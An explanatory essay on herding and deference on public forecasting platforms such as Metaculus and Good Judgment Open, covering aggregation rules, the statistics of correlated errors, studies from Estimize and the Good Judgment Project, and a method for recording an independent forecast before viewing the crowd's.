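# Herding on Public Forecasting Platforms and Forecasting Before Seeing the Crowd

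## How platforms show the crowd forecast, and what copying it costs

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are websites that post questions about future events, collect probabilities from anyone who wants to answer, and combine them into a single number, the crowd forecast. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, which has run since 2015. Lehmann (2025), in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, counts over ten thousand questions and two million individual forecasts there, and notes that crowd forecasts have appeared in European Central Bank reports and in The Economist. Good Judgment Open is the public site of the forecasting company Good Judgment, whose *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts the site's membership at more than 100,000.

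Both sites show the crowd forecast to people who are still forecasting. This helps members who want to be accurate, but it also lets them copy the crowd. A copied forecast adds to the number of forecasters but not to what they know together, so a crowd of several hundred may have only as much information as a few dozen people, or fewer.

### What a forecaster enters and sees

Each question on either site has written rules for deciding the answer. When the outcome is known, the site "resolves" the question and scores everyone who forecast on it. Many questions are yes-or-no, and Metaculus forecasters answer these by dragging a slider to a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. Other questions ask for a choice among several answers, a number, or a date.

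Forecasts on numerical questions take more work to enter. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, put the same questions about US COVID-19 cases and deaths to forecasters on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, and described how forecasts are entered on each site. On Metaculus, forecasters shape a bell-like curve over the possible values and can blend up to five such curves. Good Judgment Open divides the range into intervals, and forecasters must give each one a probability so that the total is 100%. Members of both sites can revise their forecasts as often as they like until the question closes.

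Metaculus shows its members the crowd's median forecast and the quartiles, which bracket the middle half of the forecasts. Nobody can see these values during the hidden period, which starts when a question opens.

Good Judgment Open shows the crowd forecast even to visitors without an account, so a newcomer can read it before making a first forecast. Its page for *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), captured while the question was open, listed Google at 41%, OpenAI at 20% and xAI at 14%, just above an invitation to sign up or sign in. The page for *What will be the Federal Reserve's median projection for real GDP change* (2025) had the same layout.

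It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open hides the crowd forecast from signed-in members until they have made their own. McAndrew and colleagues report that forecasters get an immediate picture of the consensus on each question they answer, which could be true whether or not the site hides it beforehand. Hiding it may make little difference, since a member can sign out and look. It is also unclear what the site shows during a question's first day or so. About a day after opening, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) showed exactly 16.67% for all six answers, which may be a placeholder. A similar question, apparently in its first week, already showed Anthropic at 34%, up 14 points in a day (Good Judgment Open, 2026).

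### How the platforms compute it

Metaculus calls its crowd forecast the Community Prediction. Metaculus' *FAQ* sets out the steps:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person.
2. Number these forecasts by age, from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest.
3. Give each a weight that rises with its number.
4. Take the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), which compared AI forecasts with the crowd forecasts of five platforms, gives the weight of forecast number t as e^√t. In that paper, t counts a single person's successive forecasts. That is hard to reconcile with step 1, which keeps only one forecast per person, so Metaculus's own numbering is the one to use.

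Going back s places from the newest forecast lowers √t from √N to roughly √N − s/(2√N), which multiplies the weight by about e^(−s/(2√N)). The number of recent forecasts needed to set the result therefore grows roughly in proportion to √N. On a question with 100 forecasters, the ten newest forecasts carry 43% of the total weight and the thirteen newest carry 53%. If those thirteen people agree, their number is the Community Prediction, whatever the other 87 think. With 10,000 forecasters, it would take only about 140 people.

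Metaculus wants the Community Prediction to respond to large changes of opinion but be fairly insensitive to outliers. Using the median limits the effect of outliers. In an example from the FAQ, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, which gives a Community Prediction of 70%. When Cedar joins at 20%, the Community Prediction falls to 60%, whereas a plain average would fall to 53%. By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster reaffirms or updates it.

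Good Judgment Open uses a simpler rule, taking the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts, according to *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. Both platforms favor recent forecasts, which makes sense when news keeps arriving, but the forecasts with the most weight therefore tend to come from people who could see the crowd forecast.

### Herding, deference and cascades

An independent estimate is a forecast that someone records before seeing the crowd forecast. Suppose a forecaster's independent estimate is 40%, based partly on a technical report that few others have read, and the crowd forecast is 70%. The forecaster might move to 60%, reasoning that the crowd is usually more accurate but has probably missed the report. This is deference, which means deliberately giving weight to the crowd forecast because it is likely to be better than one's own. If the forecaster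 instead moves to 70% and ignores the report, that is herding, which means moving towards the crowd and leaving out information of one's own.

Deferring to the crowd and herding can look identical from outside. Someone with no information beyond what the crowd already has can adopt its 70% forecast and lose nothing. Metaculus describes a simple bot that defers in this way, waiting until the community median becomes visible and then submitting it. A well-read person who does the same is herding, because their forecast leaves out what they know.

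An information cascade begins when people choose one after another and the earlier choices they can see outweigh any one person's private evidence. From then on, everyone sensibly copies the majority, so their choices add no new information. Suppose each person gets a private hint that is right two times in three, then publicly answers yes or no. If the first two people both answer yes, a third whose hint points to no has two hints against one, and also answers yes. So does everyone after that. If people facing a tie follow their own hint, the crowd locks into the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join. A majority vote among 100 people answering separately would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

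Cascades of this strict kind can occur only when answers are coarse, such as yes or no. A forecaster with a small piece of private evidence can move a probability from 70% to 67%, and the next person can see the change. Forecasting platforms are therefore better protected against these cascades than yes-or-no votes, as long as people make such small adjustments.

Agreement alone is not evidence of herding. Forecasters who have never seen each other's numbers will still converge if they read the same opinion poll, and if the poll is wrong, hiding the crowd forecast won't prevent their shared error. Lehmann's own study shows how hard it can be to separate herding from the effect of shared information. It compared Metaculus forecasts on exchange rates, mostly on whether a currency would fall more than 15% against the dollar in 2022, with a random walk, a model that assumes no trend and only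 the usual day-to-day variation. The platform's aggregate had a mean squared error of 0.0725, against 0.0421 for the random walk. The forecasters had access to the same news and could see the same median, and the size of the error cannot show which of these mattered, if either did. Separating the two requires experiments that vary what forecasters can see.

### Why correlated errors shrink a crowd

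Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes the ideal case, in which errors are independent and the noise cancels out, and adds that averaging helps less when errors are positively correlated.

Let n people forecast the same quantity. Each person's error has standard deviation σ and averages zero, and ρ is the error correlation, the degree to which any two of them are wrong in the same direction. The variance of the sum of their errors is nσ² from the individual errors plus n(n−1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

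σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

Fully independent forecasters would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, the number of fully independent people whose average would be as accurate as the actual crowd's:

n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.2, a crowd of 100 is equivalent to about 4.8 independent forecasters. As the crowd grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case.

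| Error correlation ρ | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Beyond the first few dozen people, then, a larger headcount adds little independent information unless ρ is very small. An earlier edition of the leaderboard question, which closed in November 2025, had 67 forecasters on Good Judgment Open. If their error correlation was 0.2 (an illustrative value), they were worth 4.7 independent forecasters, and another thousand like them would have raised that to just under 5.

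Readers can't detect the problem from the spread of forecasts either. Under the same assumptions, the sample variance of the individual forecasts is on average σ²(1−ρ), because an error that everyone shares moves all the forecasts together without changing the differences between them. A higher ρ therefore narrows the spread while making the average less reliable. The formulas describe a simple average of equally good forecasters, so they fit a weighted median only roughly, but a shared error shifts a median as much as a mean.

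### Ninety people copy ten

Suppose ten people estimate a probability independently, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Ninety more arrive, see the average of the ten, and submit it unchanged. The average of all 100 forecasts is then the same as the average of the first ten, with a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points. The average of 100 independent estimates would have had a standard error of 20/√100, or 2.0 points.

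Copying cut each copier's error from about 20 points to 6.3, and it didn't make the average any less accurate than the ten had left it. But the ninety copiers' own estimates went unrecorded, which is a loss only if they knew something about the question. If they were all like the Metaculus bot, the only loss was that readers could no longer tell how many people had thought about the question.

That sense could be very wrong. If 90 of 100 forecasts are the same, the median and both quartiles are equal, so the display suggests near-perfect agreement on a number whose standard error is more than six points.

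Copied forecasts also make the crowd forecast slower to respond to new information. Under Metaculus's weights, four newcomers with fresh news would outweigh ten standing forecasts, but it would take thirteen to outweigh a hundred, even if ninety of those were copies that added no information to the first ten. Withdrawing stale forecasts helps only if the copiers don't reaffirm theirs.

### Ten people merge what they know in turn

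Copying without thought is an easy target. It is more surprising that an aggregate can suffer when everybody handles the information correctly.

In a simple example, ten people forecast one after another. Each has a private signal, an independent piece of evidence with standard deviation σ, and each sees the previous person's report. The first person reports their own signal. The second averages that report equally with their own signal. The third gives two-thirds weight to the previous report, because it already contains two signals, and one-third to their own, and so on. Every report is the best possible estimate given the signals so far, so no information is lost. The tenth report is the simple average of all ten signals, with variance σ²/10.

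A platform that takes the plain average of the ten reports gives the earliest signals the most weight. The first person's signal makes up all of the first report, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on down to a tenth of the last, so its weight in the average is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or 29%. The tenth person's signal makes up a tenth of the last report and appears in no other, so its weight is 1%. The first three people's signals together have 63% of the weight.

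Summing the squared weights shows that the average of n such reports has variance σ²(2n − Hₙ)/n², where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten people the variance is 0.171σ², the same as for an average of about 5.9 independent forecasts. In longer chains, this effective number is about half the number of people. The loss is much smaller than in the copying case, where the effective number stays at ten however many copiers join.

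The loss comes entirely from the way the platform combines the reports. Someone who read only the tenth report would have the full value of ten. The same formulas can be applied to other rules, including Good Judgment Open's and a mean that uses Metaculus's weights. (The real Community Prediction is a median, which has no equally simple formula.)

| How the ten reports are combined | Worth, if all ten are independent | Worth, if each merges the last report with a private signal |
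|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 5.9 |
| Mean with Metaculus's weights | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mean of the most recent 40% | 4 | 9.0 |
| Last report alone | 1 | 10 |

No rule is best in both columns. A plain average makes full use of independent estimates, but it counts early signals repeatedly when people defer. Rules that favor recent reports do well with careful deference but discard much of the information from independent forecasters. (The table leaves out news, which is the usual reason for favoring recent reports.) So deference that improves every individual forecast can still make the aggregate worse, and how much worse depends on whether the rule for combining reports suits the way people produced them.

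The chain also assumes that each person knows how many independent signals the displayed forecast already contains, which they need to know to merge their own evidence correctly. Real forecasters rarely know this, since platforms report only how many people have forecast. Someone who sees the hundred forecasts in the copying case, and whose evidence is as good as what each of the first ten forecasters had, should give that evidence a weight of 1 in 11. If they went by the headcount, they would give it 1 in 101 and leave nearly all of what they knew out of the forecast, while feeling that they were deferring sensibly to a large crowd.

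## What happened when forecasters could and could not see the crowd

A test for harmful herding has to keep three outcomes apart: how accurate individuals are, how widely their forecasts spread, and how accurate the aggregate is. For a simple average and squared errors, one equation connects them:

average individual error = error of the average + spread

The spread here is the variance of the forecasts around their average.

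Suppose the right answer is 50, and three people say 48, 36 and 30. Their squared errors average 200. The group's average is 38, which has a squared error of 144, and the difference of 56 is the spread of their answers around that average. If each person then sees the average and moves halfway towards it, their answers become 43, 37 and 34. Two of the three are now closer to the right answer. Their average squared error drops to 158 and the spread to 14, but the group's average is still 38, so it is no more accurate than before.

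This pattern is common. In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) reanalyzed six earlier experiments with 2,236 trials, each a single group working on a single question. The spread narrowed in 90% of the trials. Whenever it narrows, the equation guarantees that individuals' accuracy improves more than the group's or declines less, so individuals can improve while the group gets worse. Neither better individual scores nor a narrower spread therefore shows whether seeing the crowd made the aggregate less accurate. That requires comparing the aggregate with what it would have been if people had forecast without looking.

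### Hiding the consensus on Estimize

Estimize is a website where financial professionals, students and others forecast company earnings per share. Each company's page showed everyone's forecasts and the site's consensus, which was a plain average. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) used logs of what users viewed to check whether each forecaster had viewed the company's page for more than five seconds before forecasting. The sample had 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 users on 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015.

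Forecasters who had looked at the page were more accurate than those who hadn't, by about 0.7 cents per share on the same announcement, but the consensus was less accurate when more people had looked. Da and Huang estimate that the consensus error would be 3.8 cents larger if everyone had looked than if nobody had, a large difference given that the median error was 3 cents.

They also split the forecasts on each announcement by whether the forecaster had looked at the crowd's forecasts, and averaged each group separately. Those who had looked had smaller individual errors in 54% of cases, but the average of those who hadn't looked was more accurate in 59%. The second comparison is somewhat unfair, because people who hadn't looked made about 64% of the forecasts on a typical announcement, and averaging more forecasts cancels out more error. People may also have looked mostly when they knew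 little.

Da and Huang call any weight on other people's forecasts herding, but much of what they found looks like deference. Let k be the weight that users give their own information, and h the weight that would make their forecasts most accurate. From the relation between a forecast's error and its distance from the consensus, Da and Huang estimated that 1 − h/k was 0.42 for people who hadn't looked at others' forecasts and 0.15 for those who had. So k was about 1.7 times h in the first group and 1.2 times h in the second. Even people who had looked gave their own information slightly too much weight on average. Looking moved them closer to the best weight for their own accuracy, but the consensus still seems to have become less accurate, much as a plain average does when careful people forecast one after another and each sees the earlier forecasts.

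To rule out the possibility that less informed people chose to look, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid its consensus and all individual forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had made a forecast. These users could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest in time from a user who could see everything, provided it was made within 24 hours. They had at least 15 pairs for each of 103 announcements.

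The results pointed the same way as the logs:

- **Individual accuracy:** users who could see the crowd had errors about 0.2 cents smaller.
- **Spread:** the standard deviation of their forecasts was 11% lower.
- **Accuracy of the aggregate:** the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth on 62 of the 103 announcements.

Da and Huang report a one-tailed p-value below 0.0001 for the last result. A simple sign test on 62 wins out of 103 gives about 0.02, which is still evidence that blind forecasting helped, though much weaker evidence.

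In a pilot covering 13 of these announcements, users made a blind forecast, then Estimize showed them the crowd and let them revise. The average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised forecast for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But for nine of those ten companies the difference was half a cent or less, while for Gilead the blind average was worse by 2.9 cents. The mean error across all 13 companies was 22.9 cents for both.

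Estimize found the results convincing, and in November 2015 it began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had made their own. Across 1,641 stocks, its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time in the year after the change, though other changes over the same period may have contributed. The gain was largest for small crowds, at 9 percentage points with ten forecasts or fewer. With more than 30 forecasts, it was 4 points, which could be due to chance.

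### Three levels of contact in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, the research project from which the company Good Judgment grew, ran a much longer experiment on geopolitical questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that 1,593 people, not counting those who traded in a prediction market, started the first year in one of three randomly assigned conditions. Some worked alone, some joined teams of up to 25 that shared information and argued on a website, and the rest were in a compromise condition that the researchers called "crowd-belief" forecasting.

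Crowd-belief forecasters also worked alone and couldn't communicate, but they saw the distribution of forecasts by others in their group. They could see both the middle of the forecasts and how much people disagreed, which is close to what Metaculus shows now.

The project measured accuracy with Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives 0.5. The researchers randomly assigned people to no forecasting training or one of two kinds of training. The figures below are averages over these three groups and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

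| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without seeing others | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing the distribution | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| In a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Over the whole year, crowd-belief forecasters were more accurate than people working alone, and team members were more accurate still. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance. Part of the teams' advantage may have come from extra training, since only they learned how to explain their forecasts and criticize each other's constructively.

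These are scores for individuals, and Estimize's users also did better individually when they could see the crowd. The two studies differ on combined forecasts. In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) combined the forecasts within each condition of the same experiment. They found that letting people see others' forecasts helped about as much as a prediction market, and that teams did best. In their conclusions, though, they claim a significant advantage over the combined forecasts of people working alone only for teams and prediction markets. The evidence for discussion is therefore fairly strong and the evidence for showing numbers is weaker, but they found no sign of the harm that Da and Huang report. Neither paper on the project gives the spread of opinion in each condition, so it is unclear whether crowd-belief forecasters bunched together.

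### Repeated estimates in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can measure all three outcomes on the same people. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and estimated each answer in five successive rounds. Between rounds, they saw nothing for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's estimates for the remaining two. They were paid for accuracy but not for agreement.

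Seeing other people's estimates sharply reduced the spread but made little difference to the error of the aggregate, which if anything fell slightly. The paper's title is therefore easy to misread, because the harm was that an observer could learn less from the estimates. As they converged on a wrong value, the truth moved towards the edge of their range or outside it. Participants also became more confident, even though the aggregate was hardly more accurate.

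The slight improvement in the aggregate seems to have been partly luck. A few students gave enormous estimates, so Lorenz and colleagues averaged the estimates with the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large numbers. Across all first estimates of the number of murders, the geometric mean was 174, the arithmetic mean was 838, and the truth was 198. In the condition that showed the group's average, people saw the arithmetic mean, which pulled their low estimates up towards the right answer.

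Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that individual estimates had improved when people exchanged information. Rauhut (2011), writing with the original team in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that this was to be expected, because if the error of the aggregate stays the same while the spread of the estimates falls, the average individual error must fall too. Both sides were right about the different outcomes they described.

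Social influence can also improve the aggregate itself. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned online participants to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control condition, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. Everyone's estimate reached the same number of people in the decentralized networks, while a few people had far more reach than the rest in the centralized ones. The group's estimate became more accurate in decentralized networks and less accurate in centralized ones.

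The average can improve after people see it because they don't all move the same fraction of the way towards it. If they did, it would stay the same. Pilgrim and Becker note that more accurate people tend to give less weight to what others think. In the earlier example, where the truth is 50, suppose the person who said 48 moves only 10% of the way towards the average of 38, while the other two move 60%. The average rises to 39.7. If the person who said 48 moves 60% and the others move 10%, it falls to 36.3.

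### Looking for copies in Metaculus data

These studies include no Metaculus experiment like Estimize's, so analysts have had to look for signs of herding in ordinary forecasts. One independent analyst used public data on 626 yes-or-no questions that had resolved within a year. He looked at the first quarter of each question's lifetime to limit the effect of news. If newcomers were increasingly copying the median, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the forecasts) should have shrunk as the crowd grew, and the median should have moved less.

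| Number of forecasters | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean interquartile range, in percentage points | 19 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Average move of the median since the previous column, in points | | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The range of forecasts held steady while the median kept changing. The analyst concluded that there was little evidence of herding, or at least that herding didn't increase with the number of forecasters.

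The second conclusion is much safer than the first, because a constant share of copiers would also leave the range steady. Suppose a quarter of all forecasters submit the exact median, and the opinions of the rest follow a bell curve. The interquartile range is then 36% narrower than it would be without the copiers, and beyond the first few people it stays that much narrower however large the crowd becomes. An observed range of 21 points could have been 33 without copying. The movement of the median doesn't rule out copying either, because the other three-quarters of forecasters would keep moving it, and so would news.

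A commenter on the analysis also found some direct evidence of copying: more Metaculus forecasts fall exactly on the median than forecasters' strong preference for multiples of 5 would explain. This doesn't show how many of the copiers had information of their own that they left out of their forecasts. Some may have been deferring to the crowd, like Metaculus's bot.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret. On 163 questions that attracted between 32 and 90 forecasters, the crowd's average squared error was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Most of the improvement came by the eighth forecaster, but that would happen however correlated the forecasters' errors were, and whether they were copying each other or reading the same news. Later forecasts were also made when the questions were easier, which may explain some of the improvement.

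Another analyst worked with individual forecasts on questions that had at least 150 forecasters in their first quarter. He drew thousands of random samples of various sizes from each question's forecasters and recalculated the Community Prediction for each sample. Larger samples did better, and the gains continued past 100 forecasters. He thought the method probably exaggerated these gains, because small samples often miss the newest forecasts. Sampling also can't undo herding, because five people drawn from a crowd of 150 may already have taken account of what many others thought, so their average may differ from what five independent people would have produced.

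Neither analysis compared forecasts made before the crowd forecast became visible with forecasts made afterwards. That comparison made the Estimize experiment informative, and the hidden period on Metaculus would allow a similar comparison. For now, the Metaculus data are compatible with either almost no harmful herding or quite a lot.

### Why the results conflict

In some of the experiments people exchanged reasons, and in others only numbers. A forecaster who sees that the crowd is at 70% can't tell whether it has taken a particular technical report into account, but a teammate who mentions the report gives everyone else something new to use. In the Good Judgment Project, team members who commented more were more accurate, although better forecasters may have had more to say. In an experiment in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), people who discussed factual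 questions online also ended up with estimates that were more accurate, and closer together, than independent ones.

Exchanging reasons can't be the whole explanation, because the decentralized networks' estimates improved even when participants saw only each other's numbers. Participants in the laboratory experiments all gave an estimate before they saw anyone else's, so the average already included what they knew. But on Estimize's ordinary pages, people could read the consensus first, so a newcomer's private information might never fully enter it.

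It also matters who has influence. In Pilgrim and Becker's model, people repeatedly adjust towards each other, and the group's average shifts by

shift ÷ s = c × r

Here s is the standard deviation of the initial estimates, and c measures how unequal people's influence is (the standard deviation of influence divided by its mean). The correlation between people's influence and their initial errors is r, with overestimates counted as positive. If everyone has equal influence, c is zero and the average doesn't move, but even a chance correlation on one question can move it a long way when influence is very unequal. For example, if c is 1 and r is 0.3, the average shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, which helps only if the shift is toward the true value.

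Da and Huang ranked Estimize users by how often others viewed their forecasts, directly or through a chain of views, and found no relation between a user's rank and their accuracy. Users gave less weight to their own information when many influential users had already forecast. When influential users raised their forecasts for a company while its share price was falling, the final consensus tended to become less accurate. A platform that displays only a median avoids some of this unequal influence, though its earliest forecasters still have more influence than later ones.

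*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of unequal influence also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. In a model that reproduces the Zurich results, from *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), the benefit of influence likewise depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy. For example, when the Zurich students estimated Switzerland's population density, their median was 130 people per square kilometer and their arithmetic mean was 2,644, while the true figure was 184. A slight pull towards the high estimates would have brought the median closer to the true figure, but a strong one would have pushed it far above.

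The method of aggregation may matter more than whether forecasters can see the crowd. Da and Huang judged Estimize by a plain average, which does badly when people defer to earlier forecasts, and left other rules to future research. The Good Judgment Project gave recent forecasts more weight and then "extremized" the result by pushing it away from 50%. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit teamwork and prediction markets with an improvement of roughly 10% over working alone. They credit better statistical methods, chiefly extremizing, with a further 35% over unweighted averaging. Ungar and colleagues found that teams did worse than prediction markets before these adjustments and better after them.

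Extremizing works because people who know little tend to stay near 50%. If half the crowd knows nothing and says 50%, and the other half has good grounds for 90%, the average of 70% is too cautious. But if the first half can see the second half's forecasts and moves to 90% as well, the average is already right, and extremizing it would make it overconfident. Ungar and colleagues similarly point out that there may be no reason to extremize when everyone gives the same forecast. So an amount of extremizing that suits independent forecasters can be too much for people who have seen each other's forecasts.

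## How to forecast before looking, and how platforms can encourage it

Metaculus members can hide the Community Prediction in their settings, as Estimize hid the crowd's forecasts from its users. Forecasting first takes little extra time, and members can still use the crowd forecast afterwards.

### The procedure

1. Hide the crowd forecast.
2. Read the resolution criteria, the rules that decide the answer. Metaculus goes by these alone and treats a question's background section only as context.
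3. Set a base rate, which is how often this kind of thing has happened before.
4. Adjust it for what is unusual about this case, then look for evidence against the result.
5. Write down a number and the reasons for it.
6. Look at the crowd forecast and read the comments.
7. Find out why the crowd differs.
8. Decide how far to move, and submit a forecast.
9. Keep both numbers.

Steps 3 to 5 follow *A Guide to Making an Initial Forecast* (Tolchard, 2022), written for the forecasting site of the research organization RAND. In the guide's election example, someone impressed by a party's resources might start by giving it an 80% chance of winning. But the party has won 55% of elections in its history and 30% in the past decade, which suggests something closer to 50%. Good polls and a weak opponent might then justify 55–65%. Tolchard also recommends a pre-mortem, in which forecasters imagine that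 their forecast was wrong and ask what could have caused the error.

The guide suggests looking for contrary evidence in other forecasters' comments, among other places. Metaculus also advises newcomers to one of its tournaments to check the comments and community forecasts for more insights. For an independent estimate, it is better to leave both until step 6.

One forecaster who has analyzed years of Metaculus data found it helpful to forecast with the Community Prediction hidden and then compare the two. The comparison gives a learner immediate feedback, even though the outcome may be years away.

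### A rocket launch, with numbers

Suppose a question asks in September whether a company's new rocket will reach orbit before the end of the year. The company plans a first launch in November. (All the figures here are invented.)

The criteria require the rocket to reach orbit, so the forecaster needs two base rates, one for launching in time and one for reaching orbit. Of twelve earlier rockets with a similar schedule, five flew in time. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to keep an estimate from a short record from being too extreme, gives 6/14, or 43%. About half of first flights reach orbit, so the starting estimate is half of 43%, or about 21%.

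This rocket is on the launch pad and has test-fired its engines, which raises the chance of a launch in time to 60%. The forecaster then looks for contrary evidence, finds that the company still has no launch license, and lowers the chance to 50%. Half of that is 25%, which the forecaster writes down along with the two base rates and "no license yet".

The crowd forecast turns out to be 45%. A commenter has linked to a notice that the regulator granted the license yesterday. This is new evidence that would matter whatever the crowd thought. The forecaster raises their probability of a launch in time to 70% and their overall estimate to 35%.

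That leaves a gap of 10 points. Most of the commenters are arguing about the launch date, and nobody mentions orbit, so some of the crowd may be answering an easier question than the one asked. That is a reason to trust the crowd less than usual. The forecaster gives the two numbers equal weight, submits 40%, and records the 25% estimate made before looking, the crowd's 45%, the submitted 40%, and the reasoning.

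Moving straight from 25% to about 45% would have given a similar number, but the forecaster wouldn't have learned about the license or noticed the possible misreading. Pointing out the misreading in a comment may also improve the crowd forecast more than adding another forecast would.

### How far to move

The best weight depends on how accurate each number is and on how much the errors overlap. Let a be the typical size of the forecaster's error, c the typical size of the crowd's, and r the correlation between the two. If neither is biased, the weight on one's own estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is

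(c² − rac) / (a² + c² − 2rac)

If the forecaster is typically off by 15 points and the crowd by 10, and their errors are uncorrelated, the forecaster's own estimate should get 31% of the weight. With a correlation of 0.5 it should get only 14%, and at 0.67 it should get no weight, so the forecaster does best by copying the crowd. If the two are equally accurate, as the forecaster assumed in the rocket example, they should get equal weight whatever the correlation, unless it is perfect, in which case the weights don't matter.

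Nobody knows these values for a particular question, but there are rough guides. Linch (2020), in *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, says that people who have spent ten times as long on a question as a good forecaster should trust their own judgment much more than the forecaster's. That advice is about one forecaster's quick opinion, and a crowd is harder to beat. *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best of the Best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, compared small groups of top forecasters with everybody else on the same questions. Groups of five never did better than the rest on average. Groups of more than 20 reliably did, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters.

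People who form their own view first may hold on to it too tightly, as Da and Huang found on Estimize. This is a good reason to do steps 6 to 8 properly instead of submitting the first number. Pilgrim and Becker observed that more accurate people tend to move less, but this can't reassure forecasters who don't know whether they are among the more accurate.

Recording both numbers should eventually help the forecaster decide how to weight them, by showing which weights would have scored best on resolved questions. But yes-or-no outcomes are very noisy. If the forecaster's errors are 15 points, the crowd's are 10, and the two are unrelated, it would take about 650 resolved questions for the crowd's advantage to reach two standard errors. The written reasons are useful much sooner, because a single question can show that the forecaster keeps missing licenses or that commenters keep misreading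 criteria.

### Other ways to see the crowd's opinion

Forecasters can still learn the Community Prediction from other sources when it is hidden. Commenters often quote it or give their own numbers. Metaculus question pages have also carried AI-written summaries that drew on recent forecasts, comments and the current Community Prediction. Metaculus's older features included email alerts for big changes in the Community Prediction and a widget that shows live forecasts on other websites. News articles also report crowd forecasts, and a prediction market's price on the same event is another crowd's forecast, possibly from some of the same people.

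It makes sense to leave market prices until step 6 and to write down any number seen by accident. A forecaster also gets only one proper chance per question to forecast without knowing the crowd's number. If they see that the crowd is at 45%, they can update next month without looking again, but they will probably remember the 45%.

Hiding only some of the other forecasts from forecasters still seems worthwhile. Estimize's blind forecasts did better on average even though the forecasters could see Wall Street's consensus.

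### Which number to submit

The forecaster in the rocket example had an independent estimate of 25% and a final view of 40%. Only one of them can count towards the Community Prediction, and forecasters disagree about which one should.

Pablo Stafforini, who was ranked 14th on Metaculus when he described his methods in an interview, often defers to the crowd almost completely. He compares his approach to blitz chess: he forecasts on five to ten questions a day, spends a few minutes on each, and says he rarely has time for the research that would convince him his opinion is worth more than the community's. A reader of the interview objected that this can be right for the individual but bad for the group, like a stock market in which everyone buys index funds. Index funds hold every stock in proportion to its size, so their buyers rely on other investors to work out what each company is worth.

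Stafforini gave three answers. Deference should correct itself, because people defer only while they expect the crowd to be more reliable than they are. Knowing when to defer is also a skill, and a platform can measure it only if it lets people defer. If the people running a platform don't want deference, they should change the scoring instead of asking forecasters not to defer.

The first answer is the weakest. In the earlier case of ninety people copying ten, copying makes each copier more accurate, so none of them has a reason to stop. It also makes the crowd forecast worse, but nobody can see that happening. On a long-range question, forecasters may get no feedback for years.

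The second is correct but incomplete. Someone who uses forecasts to make decisions wants the most accurate number available, and 40% is a better answer for them than 25%.

Stafforini mentions a proposal to subtract the crowd's score from each forecaster's, so that copying the crowd scores zero. This removes the reward for pure copying, but it doesn't change which number a forecaster should submit. The forecaster can't affect the crowd's score, so subtracting it changes the score of every possible forecast by the same amount. Metaculus's scoring rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by submitting what they believe. A forecaster who has seen the crowd and now believes 40% should submit 40% with or without the subtraction.

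So no proper score can make people ignore the crowd once they have looked at it. To get the 25%, the platform has to collect it before they look. If a question is still in its hidden period, the forecaster can submit 25% and change it later, and the forecasting history will include both numbers. Otherwise, it makes sense to submit 40% and give the 25%, with the reasons for it, in a comment.

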